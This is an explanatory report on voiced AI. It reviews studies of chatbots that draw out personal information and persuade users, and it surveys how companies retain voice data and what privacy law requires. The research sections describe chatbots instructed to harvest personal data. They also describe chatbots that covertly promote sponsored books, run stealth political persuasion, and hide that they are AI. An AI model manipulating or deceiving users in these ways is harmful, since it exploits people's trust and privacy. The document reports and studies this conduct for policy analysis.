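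## Eliciting personal information and using it to influence people

A common worry is that companies or criminals could use voiced AI to manipulate people. The argument combines four claims: an AI can get people to reveal personal information, that information helps it influence them, a voice makes it better at eliciting information or influencing people, and someone has a motive to use it this way. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a chatbot that gets people to reveal personal information may still be bad at persuading them.

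### Getting people to reveal more

Long before language models existed, researchers showed that computers could draw out intimate information. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) ran two experiments on what makes people more likely to tell a computer personal things. People disclosed more when the computer first revealed something about itself. Disclosure also depended on the order of the conversation, which might, for example, start with hobbies and only later reach regrets.

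Moon's second experiment provided evidence that intimate exchanges can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. Getting people to disclose personal information may therefore influence them even if nobody uses that information.

Reciprocal disclosure can also reduce trust. Park, Lee and Yoon, at Yonsei University in South Korea, found that people disclosed more deeply to a software agent that disclosed more intimate things about itself, but they liked and trusted it less. They also expected to become closer in the long run to an agent that kept to general remarks. Intimate disclosures by a system may therefore elicit more information at first but reduce the trust needed to influence people later.

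In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues tested language models that they had instructed to collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 text chatbots, which combined three models with four sets of instructions. One set was ordinary. The other three had the chatbot ask for personal details openly, help with the user's request before asking, or offer sympathy and reassurance as well.

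All three data-seeking chatbots collected more personal details than the ordinary chatbot, which rarely asked for any. The open and help-first chatbots collected the most, but people often lied to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had used an open or help-first chatbot, four a sympathetic one and three an ordinary one. Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the most effective, even though it collected less, because people saw it as less of a privacy risk and gave it more truthful answers.

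A chatbot that collects more personal details doesn't necessarily collect more true ones. In an invented example, an open chatbot collects ten details per person, of which 40% are false, leaving six true ones. A sympathetic chatbot collects seven, of which 5% are false, leaving 6.65 true ones, and its operator can rely more on the details it collects.

People mostly revealed fairly harmless information. They shared their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health conditions and income less often. The larger of two versions of the same model collected more personal information than the smaller one, partly because it asked several questions in quick succession.

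The researchers used a form to invite 50 new people to provide personal details in return for a more personalised chat, and only 12 (24%) provided any. They compared this with the two chatbot groups they chose as the most productive, in which 39 of 40 people (97.5%) and 40 of 43 (93%) disclosed something.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the chatbots' instructions. The researchers recruited the form group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and the form had a button for continuing without giving any details. A chatbot could ask repeatedly, and mentioning a single hobby in passing counted as disclosure. The comparison with the ordinary chatbot was randomized, so it is better evidence that instructions can make a chatbot draw out more information.

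All of these chatbots used text. A voice might make the sympathetic approach more convincing, and users would have less time to invent a false name when speaking. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people disclosed more to the warmer of two voices but disclosed most in text. Nobody knows whether a chatbot designed to elicit personal information would collect more if it spoke.

### Whether personal information makes persuasion stronger

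The evidence is mixed on whether an AI persuades people better when it has information about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that giving a model information about the user made it more persuasive, but the gain was small compared with those from using a larger model or from further training after the model had learned from general text.

Facts about the issue seemed to matter more for persuasion than facts about the user. Each additional piece of information the AI gave was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. A chatbot can supply such information without knowing anything about the user.

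Tailoring can also fail if the AI misjudges the person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes experiments with donation appeals. Messages that matched the recipient could do better than generic ones, but messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse.

This matters for any plan to tailor messages to traits inferred from a voice. Suppose a correct match raises persuasion by *g*, a mismatch lowers it by *l*, and the software identifies the trait correctly with probability *q*. The average effect is *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain and loss are equal, the software must be right more than half the time. Software that is right 70% of the time would then produce 40% of the full gain, while messages aimed at people flagged by the depression detector in the earlier example, whose positive results are right 31% of the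 time, would reduce persuasion on average. But people may not notice a subtle mismatch, such as a slightly gentler tone, so the loss could be smaller than the gain.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* cites two studies that found no persuasive effect of personalisation. Even so, ordinary products already personalise their answers. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Claude and ChatGPT let users share details such as their occupation, interests or values, and store memories about them to shape later answers.

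Personal information might also influence people more slowly, by helping an AI build a relationship with them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and neither for a third.

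The Google DeepMind researchers found that personalisation did not make people feel closer to the model, report disclosing more, or accept more of the impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with personalised models were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take the advice. The model with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The gap narrowed over the following days.

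Two results pointed the other way. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with the model that had memory, and people who used it accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions in the over-reliance test. Both findings were exploratory and came from among many comparisons, so either could be due to chance.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the model, disclosed more and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. Repeated use may therefore matter more than how much information the model has. That could give voice an advantage, since people in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent more time with the engaging voice than with text.

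The most worrying positive result involves information that people did not knowingly provide. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked aloud to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone.

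People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations (53%) when it had the data, compared with 12 of 46 (26%) when it did not. The odds of moving were about 3.2 times as high with the data, although with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not.

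The chatbot always received the sensor data and the instructions together, so either could have made the difference. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions. A chatbot with no sensor data might persuade just as well if it were told to be more assertive. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of their judgements when the chatbot had both data and instructions, but in 15.1% when it had instructions alone. The data therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but this test did not measure whether that change made it more persuasive.

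A voiced AI could similarly use emotion inferred from the sound of someone's voice. But software is still poor at inferring emotion from natural speech, and Wei and colleagues did not test this use. Their participants spoke in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether speaking made them easier to persuade.

### Whether a spoken AI persuades better than a written one

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a spoken or written version of the same language model and measured which one changes more minds. The closest is *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 tried to change people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid."

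The 24 people who used the audio version moved further towards GPT-5's position than nine people who discussed an unrelated topic, so a spoken AI can persuade people. The 32 people who discussed the same kind of claim by text also moved further than the nine. But the researchers did not test whether the audio and text groups differed from each other. With groups this small, such a test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.75 standard deviations. People in the audio group also saw a transcript, so they could read GPT-5's arguments as well as hear them.

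A spoken AI may argue less effectively than a text AI, which can deliver long replies quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

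When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people's attitudes changed, whether or not the claims were accurate.

Speech also limits how many claims an AI can make. If it talks at 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute conversation, it says 1,050 words. The unrestricted text AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and the restricted one about 350. A voiced AI might therefore be less persuasive than the unrestricted text AI but more persuasive than the restricted one. This estimate assumes that people take in spoken claims as well as written ones, and that the voice itself doesn't affect how persuasive the AI is.

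A voice could also persuade through apparent conviction or warmth, which a count of claims doesn't measure. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither result is about voiced AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues list spoken conversation as a subject for future research.

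The evidence on trust is no stronger. In the 2018 Cleverbot experiment, trust did not clearly increase when the chatbot spoke or when people spoke to it. Albrecht and colleagues describe research in which voice chatbots initially had benefits over text, including less loneliness, but these benefits weakened with longer use. If voice does increase trust at first, that effect could also fade.

Voice might help a persuader by getting people to talk more. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. Spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones, and students explored a wider range of ideas in them. These differences would give an AI more to respond to, but they don't show that the students were easier to persuade.

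### Commercial motives

AI companies have a commercial motive to influence their users. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that language models are expensive to run and that their use is growing faster than the revenue they bring in. Advertising could help close the gap, and major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI services. Between 30% and 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

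Salvi and colleagues tested how well such promotion could work. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a text chatbot built on one of five leading models. Behind the scenes, they had randomly labelled a fifth of the titles as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
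| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

The effect came from active promotion, since listing sponsored books first in the chat had no significant advantage over search. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. When the chatbot promoted the books covertly, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias.

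The experiment did not vary how much the chatbot knew about each person, so it is not evidence that personal information made the promotion work. A chatbot could steer many purchases just by recommending one product more enthusiastically than another. The stakes were also low, since most people gave up their book for a dollar when offered the choice. They might resist the promotion more when choosing a mortgage.

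Covert political persuasion seems much harder in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

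If attitudes follow a bell curve, the covert campaign would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, while the open conversation would move them to the 64th. An advertiser can bring up its subject more easily than a covert political campaigner can, because someone shopping for a book has already asked for a recommendation, whereas people may rarely raise a subject such as basic income.

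Persuasion can wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. This decline matters less to a seller, who only needs the effect to last until the customer pays.

### Fraud by voice

Fraudsters also have a financial motive, and they need only a few people to believe them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could help scammers who are now limited by the number of people they can employ. A voiced AI could hold many phone conversations at once, and the people it talks to may not realise it is software. Gausen and colleagues found that instructing a model to play a human character can make it much less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

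Someone's taste in books may help an advertiser, but a fraudster also has more use for an account number or the name of their bank. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, people gave the chatbots plenty of everyday details, but some refused to provide contact information. None of these experiments simulated a scam call, so they can't show whether scammers would defraud more people with a synthetic voice than with text messages.

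### When disclosure helps the user

People often have good reasons to tell an AI about themselves. An assistant that doesn't know someone takes blood thinners can't warn them that a common painkiller may be dangerous. Someone who explains why they want to leave their job should get better advice than someone who only asks for a list of vacancies. Even sensing can help the user. Wei and colleagues also describe coaching systems that use bodily signals to respond to stress or fatigue.

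A chatbot that draws out more personal information is not necessarily manipulative. One participant who used a sympathetic chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' experiment planned to follow some of its advice in real life. A chatbot that never asked personal questions would protect privacy, but its answers would often be generic or unsafe.

This defence works best when the information is relevant to the request. Another participant asked for help changing jobs and expected questions about their skills, but the chatbot asked for their name and age. But relevance is not a reliable test of good intentions. People found the sympathetic chatbots' questions relevant and natural, even though the researchers had instructed those chatbots to collect personal data.

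Claims that personalisation benefits people also need evidence. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people did not rate the personalised models as more competent than the ordinary one. If knowing more about people does little to help an AI influence them, it may sometimes do little to improve its advice too. It should help most when a particular fact, such as which medicine someone takes or what they are allergic to, changes the correct answer.

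### How much of the argument holds

| Claim | Evidence from text | Evidence from voice |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can draw out personal information | Established, though much of the information was mild and some was false | Warmer instructions drew more disclosure, but nobody appears to have tested a voiced AI told to collect data |
| Personal information makes an AI more persuasive | Mixed: small gains, null results and harm from wrong guesses | One experiment with 24 speakers used heart rate and pupil size, not vocal cues |
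| A voice makes an AI better at collecting information or persuading | Text provides the comparison | A spoken AI can persuade, but an advantage over text is extrapolation |
| Someone has a motive | Established for advertising, and clear for fraud | The same motives apply, but the extra profit from using a voice is unknown |

The full argument about voice manipulation therefore depends on a step that researchers have hardly tested. But AI can influence people even if some steps in that argument don't hold. Salvi and colleagues' text chatbots nearly tripled the share of people who chose sponsored books, and there was no evidence that personal information was responsible. The case for concern about persuasive AI is currently much stronger than the case that a voice makes it worse.

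## What companies keep of voice conversations and what the law requires

Several of the largest AI companies protect recordings of conversations more than transcripts. OpenAI and Google train models on recordings only if the user agrees, but they may train on the transcripts without asking again. Similarly, the law gives a voice special protection mainly when a company uses it to identify someone, while it protects words according to their subject. If someone tells a chatbot about a miscarriage, the transcript includes it too, so a rule that covers only audio does not protect the most sensitive part of the conversation.

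### From the microphone to the server

A smart speaker listens for its wake word by matching patterns of sound on the device. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker normally sends no audio to the company until it detects the word or someone presses a button. The recording then includes a fraction of a second from before the word. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the guidance published with it, last updated in October 2026, Google's assistant, Gemini, may begin recording a few seconds before activation, which is long enough to catch the end of a private remark.

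Wake-word detectors also make mistakes. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gives "Alex" as an example of a word that can accidentally set off an Echo. Amazon's servers check the audio again and end the stream if they don't detect the wake word. If Gemini responds to a false activation, Google treats the recording like any other request and also uses the transcript to reduce future mistakes.

Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company deletes accidental recordings from its smart glasses within 90 days of detecting the mistake. If its software doesn't detect the mistake, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year. Meta may therefore keep an overheard conversation longer if it sounds like a real request.

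Chatbot voice modes create a different risk, because the microphone stays open throughout the conversation. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* says that the Live mode may respond when people are talking to one another, and that a conversation can continue while the phone is locked. Claude's default voice mode also listens continuously, though users can choose to hold down a button to speak instead, according to Anthropic's *Use voice mode*. Google tells people to get permission before recording others in a Live chat, which they can't do before an accidental activation.

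A device can process a spoken request itself or send the recording to a server. Amazon has removed the first option. Reid reported in *Amazon quietly disables two key privacy features in its Alexa speakers* that all Alexa devices would send their recordings to the cloud from 28 March 2025.

Apple processes some requests on the device. If the user turns on the newer Siri AI, Apple sends other requests to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, neither stores the data nor lets the company access it. But Apple does store search requests made through Siri unless the user turns this off, so a spoken question about an infection could leave a written query on Apple's servers even though no recording remains.

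### How long the audio and the transcript last

The table compares the companies' main consumer services. "Opt-in" means that the user has to agree first.

| Service | How long audio lasts | How long the transcript lasts | Use in training | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice (Live) | 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Audio: opt-in. Transcripts: if "Improve the model for everyone" is on | OpenAI's teams, for clips that users share |
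| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with "Keep activity" off | Same as audio | Audio: opt-in. Transcripts: if "Keep activity" is on | Google's reviewers and contractors, for a subset of chats; some audio after opt-in |
| Claude | Dictation: until transcription. Voice mode: no period in Anthropic's guide | In the chat history until the user deletes it | Dictation: no use of audio; text only if the user allows it | No rule specific to audio in the guide |
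| Siri | No storage by default; up to two years after opt-in, longer for reviewed clips | Search queries stored by default; full transcripts up to two years after opt-in | Audio and full transcripts: opt-in. Search queries and technical data: by default | Only Apple employees, for audio after opt-in |
| Alexa | Until the user deletes it, or 3 or 18 months; no storage if the user chooses | Same as audio, but 30 days if the user chooses not to save recordings | Yes, with a setting to manage the use of recordings | Human reviewers, for a very small sample |
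| Meta AI on glasses | Up to one year | Up to one year | Yes | Trained reviewers, who hear audio with altered pitch |

Companies that keep recordings for longer hold much more audio of each person. Suppose someone talks for six minutes a day, about as long as people with the engaging voice did in the MIT and OpenAI trial. At any time, the company would hold three hours of their speech with 30-day retention, about 37 hours with one-year retention, and about 55 hours with 18-month retention. Anyone who later wanted to recognise the speaker or infer something from the voice would then have more material to use, including with software that doesn't exist yet.

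The rules can also differ within one company. According to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*, the company keeps the audio of a message dictated to ChatGPT for as long as the chat stays in the user's history. That recording may therefore stay on OpenAI's servers for years, while audio from a spoken conversation with ChatGPT stays there for a month. Anthropic deletes dictation recordings after converting them to text, according to its *What personal data is collected when using dictation*.

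ChatGPT's older Standard mode deletes audio once it is transcribed, unless the user has agreed to share it for training. OpenAI will retire that mode on December 11, 2026, and move its users to Live, which keeps clips for 30 days. OpenAI will then keep more audio from users who change nothing.

Live doesn't technically need to keep recordings for a month after a chat. DuckDuckGo, a search company that sells itself on privacy, offers voice chat using an OpenAI model. It promises in *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?* that neither company stores the audio after the chat ends. OpenAI's model still has to process the speech, but keeping the recording afterwards is a choice. A company may do so to investigate abuse or let users replay a conversation, for example.

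Whether Meta keeps voice recordings also depends on its policy, which varies by product and country. MacRumors (2025) reported that in April 2025 Meta removed the setting that let owners of its glasses stop it from storing recordings. They can still delete recordings afterwards or turn off the wake word. On its Quest headsets, Meta stores transcripts by default and audio only if the user chooses. In India, it gives owners of the glasses separate storage settings for audio and transcripts.

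Deleting the audio before the transcript can leave no recording to correct transcription errors. OpenAI warns that its transcripts are not verbatim and may be wrong when people talk over one another or there is background noise. If the software turned "I'd never hurt him" into "I'd hurt him", the incorrect transcript could be the only record of the remark after 30 days.

### Training and human review

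A model trained on a conversation retains some of what it learned even after the company deletes the conversation. Amazon acknowledges that it may keep using systems it trained on a customer's data after deleting the data. OpenAI lets people stop sharing audio, but may keep using clips that it has already separated from their accounts.

Letting a company train on chats can also mean it stores them for longer. Under its October 2025 rules, Anthropic keeps a Claude user's chats in its back-end systems for up to 30 days if the user refuses to allow training. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps them for up to five years, as *Anthropic Privacy Update* reported when the company introduced the choice. A breach could therefore expose more chats from users who agree.

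Defaults matter because many people never open the settings. Mistral AI, a French company, says it may train on the voice messages of its free and individual paying customers unless they opt out. Google and OpenAI ask for permission first. If only 10% of users ever change a setting, a company that asks first gets recordings from 10% of its users, and one that relies on an opt-out gets them from 90%, even if both groups have the same opinions about privacy.

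Human reviewers listen to recordings mainly to find the software's mistakes. An Amazon reviewer might notice, for example, that Alexa gave the weather for Boston when the customer had asked about Austin. The reviewer needs the original audio because a transcript may contain the error they are looking for.

The companies try to hide the speaker's identity. Google removes the link to the user's account before sending chats to contractors. Apple labels recordings with a random identifier that changes several times an hour, and its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* promises that only Apple employees hear the audio. Meta changes the pitch of the voice. None of these steps removes a name that someone says aloud, and changing the pitch leaves recognisable features such as accent.

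Turning off training doesn't always prevent human review. Google may still have people check chats for safety when "Keep activity" is off or the chat is temporary. It advises users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which is hard to follow for someone who came to the chatbot to talk about something private, such as an affair.

### Advertising

Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and has promised to tell users if that changes. Apple rules out using Siri requests to build marketing profiles. Amazon uses Alexa for interest-based advertising, so someone who asks for recipe ideas might see ads for cooking utensils. Customers can turn this off.

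Meta (2025) went further, announcing that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's spoken and typed interactions with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. According to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*, it excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion and political views. Those examples don't include money, though a conversation about unpaid debts could be useful to a lender and embarrassing to the borrower.

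Advertisers can target people using only the words they say. If a user says they are planning a hiking trip, Meta can show them ads for boots without analysing the sound of their voice. A ban on advertising based on the sound of a voice would therefore barely affect this kind of targeting.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a conversation removes it from view at once, but copies can remain. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete a chat from its systems, and may keep data longer for legal reasons or if it has removed identifying details. If humans have reviewed a chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, because it has already disconnected that copy from the user's account.

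Amazon deletes recordings and transcripts on request but may keep other records of the same interactions, such as the products a customer searched for or the reminders they set. The makers of third-party Alexa apps, called "skills", may also have received the transcripts, but they don't receive the recordings.

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted it as evidence. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who weren't parties to the lawsuit.

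Police and prosecutors can also demand data that a company still has, so the surest protection is not to keep it. If Anthropic deletes a dictated recording after transcribing it, it can't later hand over the audio, but it can still hand over the transcript.

### Cases against the companies

Government enforcement over voice recordings began well before today's voiced language models. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. According to the complaint, Amazon kept written transcripts after deleting recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from improving its products with voice data that customers had asked it to delete.

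The complaint relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which applies to children under 13. If a company had kept an adult's transcript after deleting the recording, the adult would have had a weaker case under federal law, because the United States has no general privacy statute that gives everyone the same right.

Siri users sued Apple over accidental activation in 2019, after press reports that contractors checking recordings were hearing private conversations. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025. Eligible people could claim up to $20 per device. At the full $20, the settlement would have covered at most 4.75 million devices, before lawyers' fees.

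Apple denied wrongdoing. It said it settled to move on from concerns about third-party reviewers that it had "already addressed in 2019" (MacDailyNews, *Apple*, 2025). The plaintiffs also suspected that advertisers had received what Siri overheard. Apple denied that too, and the settlement didn't establish who was right. Apple (2025) repeated that it keeps Siri audio only if users opt in.

In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant, also without admitting fault. In July 2025, a federal judge in Seattle allowed users across the country to sue Amazon together over Alexa.

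The largest sum was the $1.375 billion that Google agreed to pay Texas in May 2025 to settle several privacy claims. One claim was that Google had collected voiceprints and face scans without proper consent. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that a program can use to recognise a speaker. The settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing, so it's unclear how much of the total was for the voiceprints.

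These cases involved children, accidental recordings or voiceprints. None tested whether a company may keep and train on what an adult deliberately tells a voiced chatbot, which is the more common situation.

### When European law treats a voice as biometric

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a transcript linked to their account. A company needs a legal basis for each use of either, such as consent, a contract or its own "legitimate interests". Google relies on consent to train on Gemini audio from people in the EU and UK, so their audio isn't used for training unless they agree. It relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with their chats, so people who don't want their chats used this way have to change a setting or object.

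The GDPR lets companies process "special categories" of data only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. A voice can fall under these rules in two ways. The first is as biometric data, which the GDPR defines as data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Biometric data is a special category when the purpose of processing it is to identify someone uniquely.

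A voice recording meets that test if the company turns the voice into a template so that a smart speaker can tell members of a household apart. Google therefore relies on consent for Voice Match, its feature for recognising users. An ordinary recording of a request for the weather doesn't meet the test merely because it contains a voice.

The second way is through inference. Software that analyses someone's voice for signs of depression may not identify them, but it produces data about their health, which is also a special category. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that this protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a company can't avoid the rules by arguing that its detector is usually wrong. Estimates of age or mood would often fall outside the rules, because neither is a special category.

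The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines on voice assistants in 2021. It described voice data as inherently biometric, which is broader than the GDPR's definition suggests, but applied the strict rules only when the data is used to identify someone or its content is sensitive. It recommended storing voice templates on the user's device and filtering out background voices. It also said that waking an assistant by mistake does not count as consent to the recording. A company that discovers such a recording should delete it unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

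These guidelines don't bind courts, and they predate chatbots that hold long conversations. Their advice on accidental activation is still relevant, but they are based on the assumption that people give short commands, which reveal much less than an hour-long conversation about a marriage would.

### When a remark is special-category data

The special categories also include information revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. This applies whether someone speaks or types the information, so "I've started chemotherapy" is health data in a recording, a transcript or a typed message.

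The GDPR's list of specially protected data doesn't match what people would be embarrassed to reveal. Criminal convictions and offences have a separate rule, and debts have no special protection. A user who admits to losing their savings by gambling gets only the GDPR's ordinary safeguards, unless the remark also reveals an addiction.

In October 2024 the Court of Justice decided that orders from an online pharmacy were health data, even when the medicines didn't need a prescription and the customer might have bought them for someone else. By the same reasoning, a question to a voice assistant about treatment for chlamydia could count as health data even if the user was asking for a friend.

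This is awkward for companies that train on conversations, because legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions for special categories of data. In its 2023 judgment, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the strict rules cover the whole set. That adds to the difficulty, because almost any large collection of chats will contain someone's diagnosis.

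Courts have not always applied that logic strictly to AI. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training models on public posts, although some were bound to contain sensitive details. The ruling was preliminary, and training on private chatbot conversations is harder for a company to defend because users have not made them public.

### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act draws the sharpest legal distinction between audio and text. It defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include their voice but not the content of what they type. Since February 2025, the Act has banned these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

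Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, a system that infers emotion only from the content of a text falls outside the definition. An employer that analysed the sound of call-centre workers' voices to find out who was angry would break the rule. If it instead used a language model to look for anger in the transcripts alone, this ban would not apply, though the GDPR still would.

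The EU AI Act allows emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools, but from August 2, 2026, it requires organisations that use it to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk and sets requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight, though EU lawmakers have moved to postpone those requirements to December 2027.

It is unclear whether voiced language models meet this definition. A model that takes in sound directly may soften its reply when a user's voice breaks, without producing a label such as "sad". A company could argue that the model's purpose is conversation, not emotion recognition, while a regulator could answer that responding to emotion requires inferring it. Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a raised voice or a whisper, counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion.

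The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by certain traits, including race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The ban could cover a program that guessed a user's ethnic origin from their accent, but it would not cover one that guessed it from the places and holidays they mentioned in a transcript, because that program would be using their words rather than biometric data.

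### American law on voiceprints and children's speech

Illinois has the best-known American law on biometrics, passed in 2008. Under it, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric identifiers, why, and for how long, and must get a written release. The company must destroy the identifiers once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

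The law covers voiceprints but explicitly excludes writing samples, so it does not apply to typed conversations or transcripts. For recordings, plaintiffs usually have to argue that the company extracted measurements that could identify them, not just that it stored the sound. A service that transcribes speech and never tries to recognise the speaker has a good defence, though people outside the company may find it hard to check what the software does.

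In 2023 the state's supreme court decided that each collection could be a separate violation. A speaker that unlawfully took the same person's voiceprint 300 times could then have cost its maker $300,000, even at the lower rate. A 2024 amendment allows that person to recover only once, which reduces the figure to $1,000.

California's privacy law comes closer to protecting the recording itself. Its definition of biometric information includes recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, even if no one has done so yet, provided the company uses or intends to use the information to establish identity.

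Under federal rules for children, a recording of a child's voice is personal information, so a company normally needs a parent's permission to collect it. The company doesn't need permission if it uses the audio only in place of typing, to respond to the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A service can therefore let a seven-year-old ask about dinosaurs aloud without a parent's permission, but it needs permission to save the recording to train its speech recogniser.

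### Companion chatbots

New state laws on companion chatbots deal more with how the chatbots interact with users than with how companies handle recordings. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companion services to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. Services must also have a procedure for responding when someone expresses thoughts of suicide.

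California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements on suicide. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind known minors of this at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. Both laws apply to spoken and typed companions, but neither sets a retention period for audio or transcripts.

California's law on AI companions exempts a stand-alone voice assistant speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship across conversations nor produces responses likely to stir the user's emotions. The exemption would cover a speaker that sets timers and plays songs. It less clearly covers Alexa+, which Amazon says remembers what customers have discussed and sounds excited or empathetic when appropriate. Even without the exemption, the law would apply only if the product could meet a person's social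 needs, which is part of the law's definition of a companion.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots forbids companies to sell or share what users tell such a chatbot, with limited exceptions, or to use it to choose which products to advertise to them. The law covers both spoken and typed input, so a company can't avoid it by deleting the recording and keeping the transcript. However, a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the law even if someone regularly uses it to talk about their depression.

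## Which rules for voice data the evidence supports

One argument for protecting voice data more strictly than text is that people already expect it. Johann Melzner, Andrea Bonezzi and Tom Meyvis tested this in *Speaking in Private*, a 2023 working paper since published in *Management Science*. In three studies, with 175, 223 and 113 participants, people answered questions about themselves by speaking or typing, then rated how acceptable they found five "information flows", or ways their answers could be passed on beyond the survey. Those who spoke were less accepting than those who typed.

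In the third study, speaking lowered acceptability by about 1.1 points. Speakers' stronger sense of owning their answers statistically explained roughly 0.4 of this. Speakers and typists did not differ significantly in how much they expected their answers to be kept permanently or to reach other people. The lower acceptability therefore seems to reflect what people think should happen to their words, so telling them what does happen may not remove it.

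In another experiment in *Speaking in Private*, 174 people aged about 20 used Google to plan a trip to Atlanta, either by typing or by speaking. About 45 minutes later, on a different laptop, they saw a restaurant advertisement supposedly based on their searches. Those who had spoken felt more strongly that the advertisement violated their privacy (4.08 against 3.52 out of 7), though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). They were also less interested in the restaurant (3.47 against 3.94, p = 0.034).

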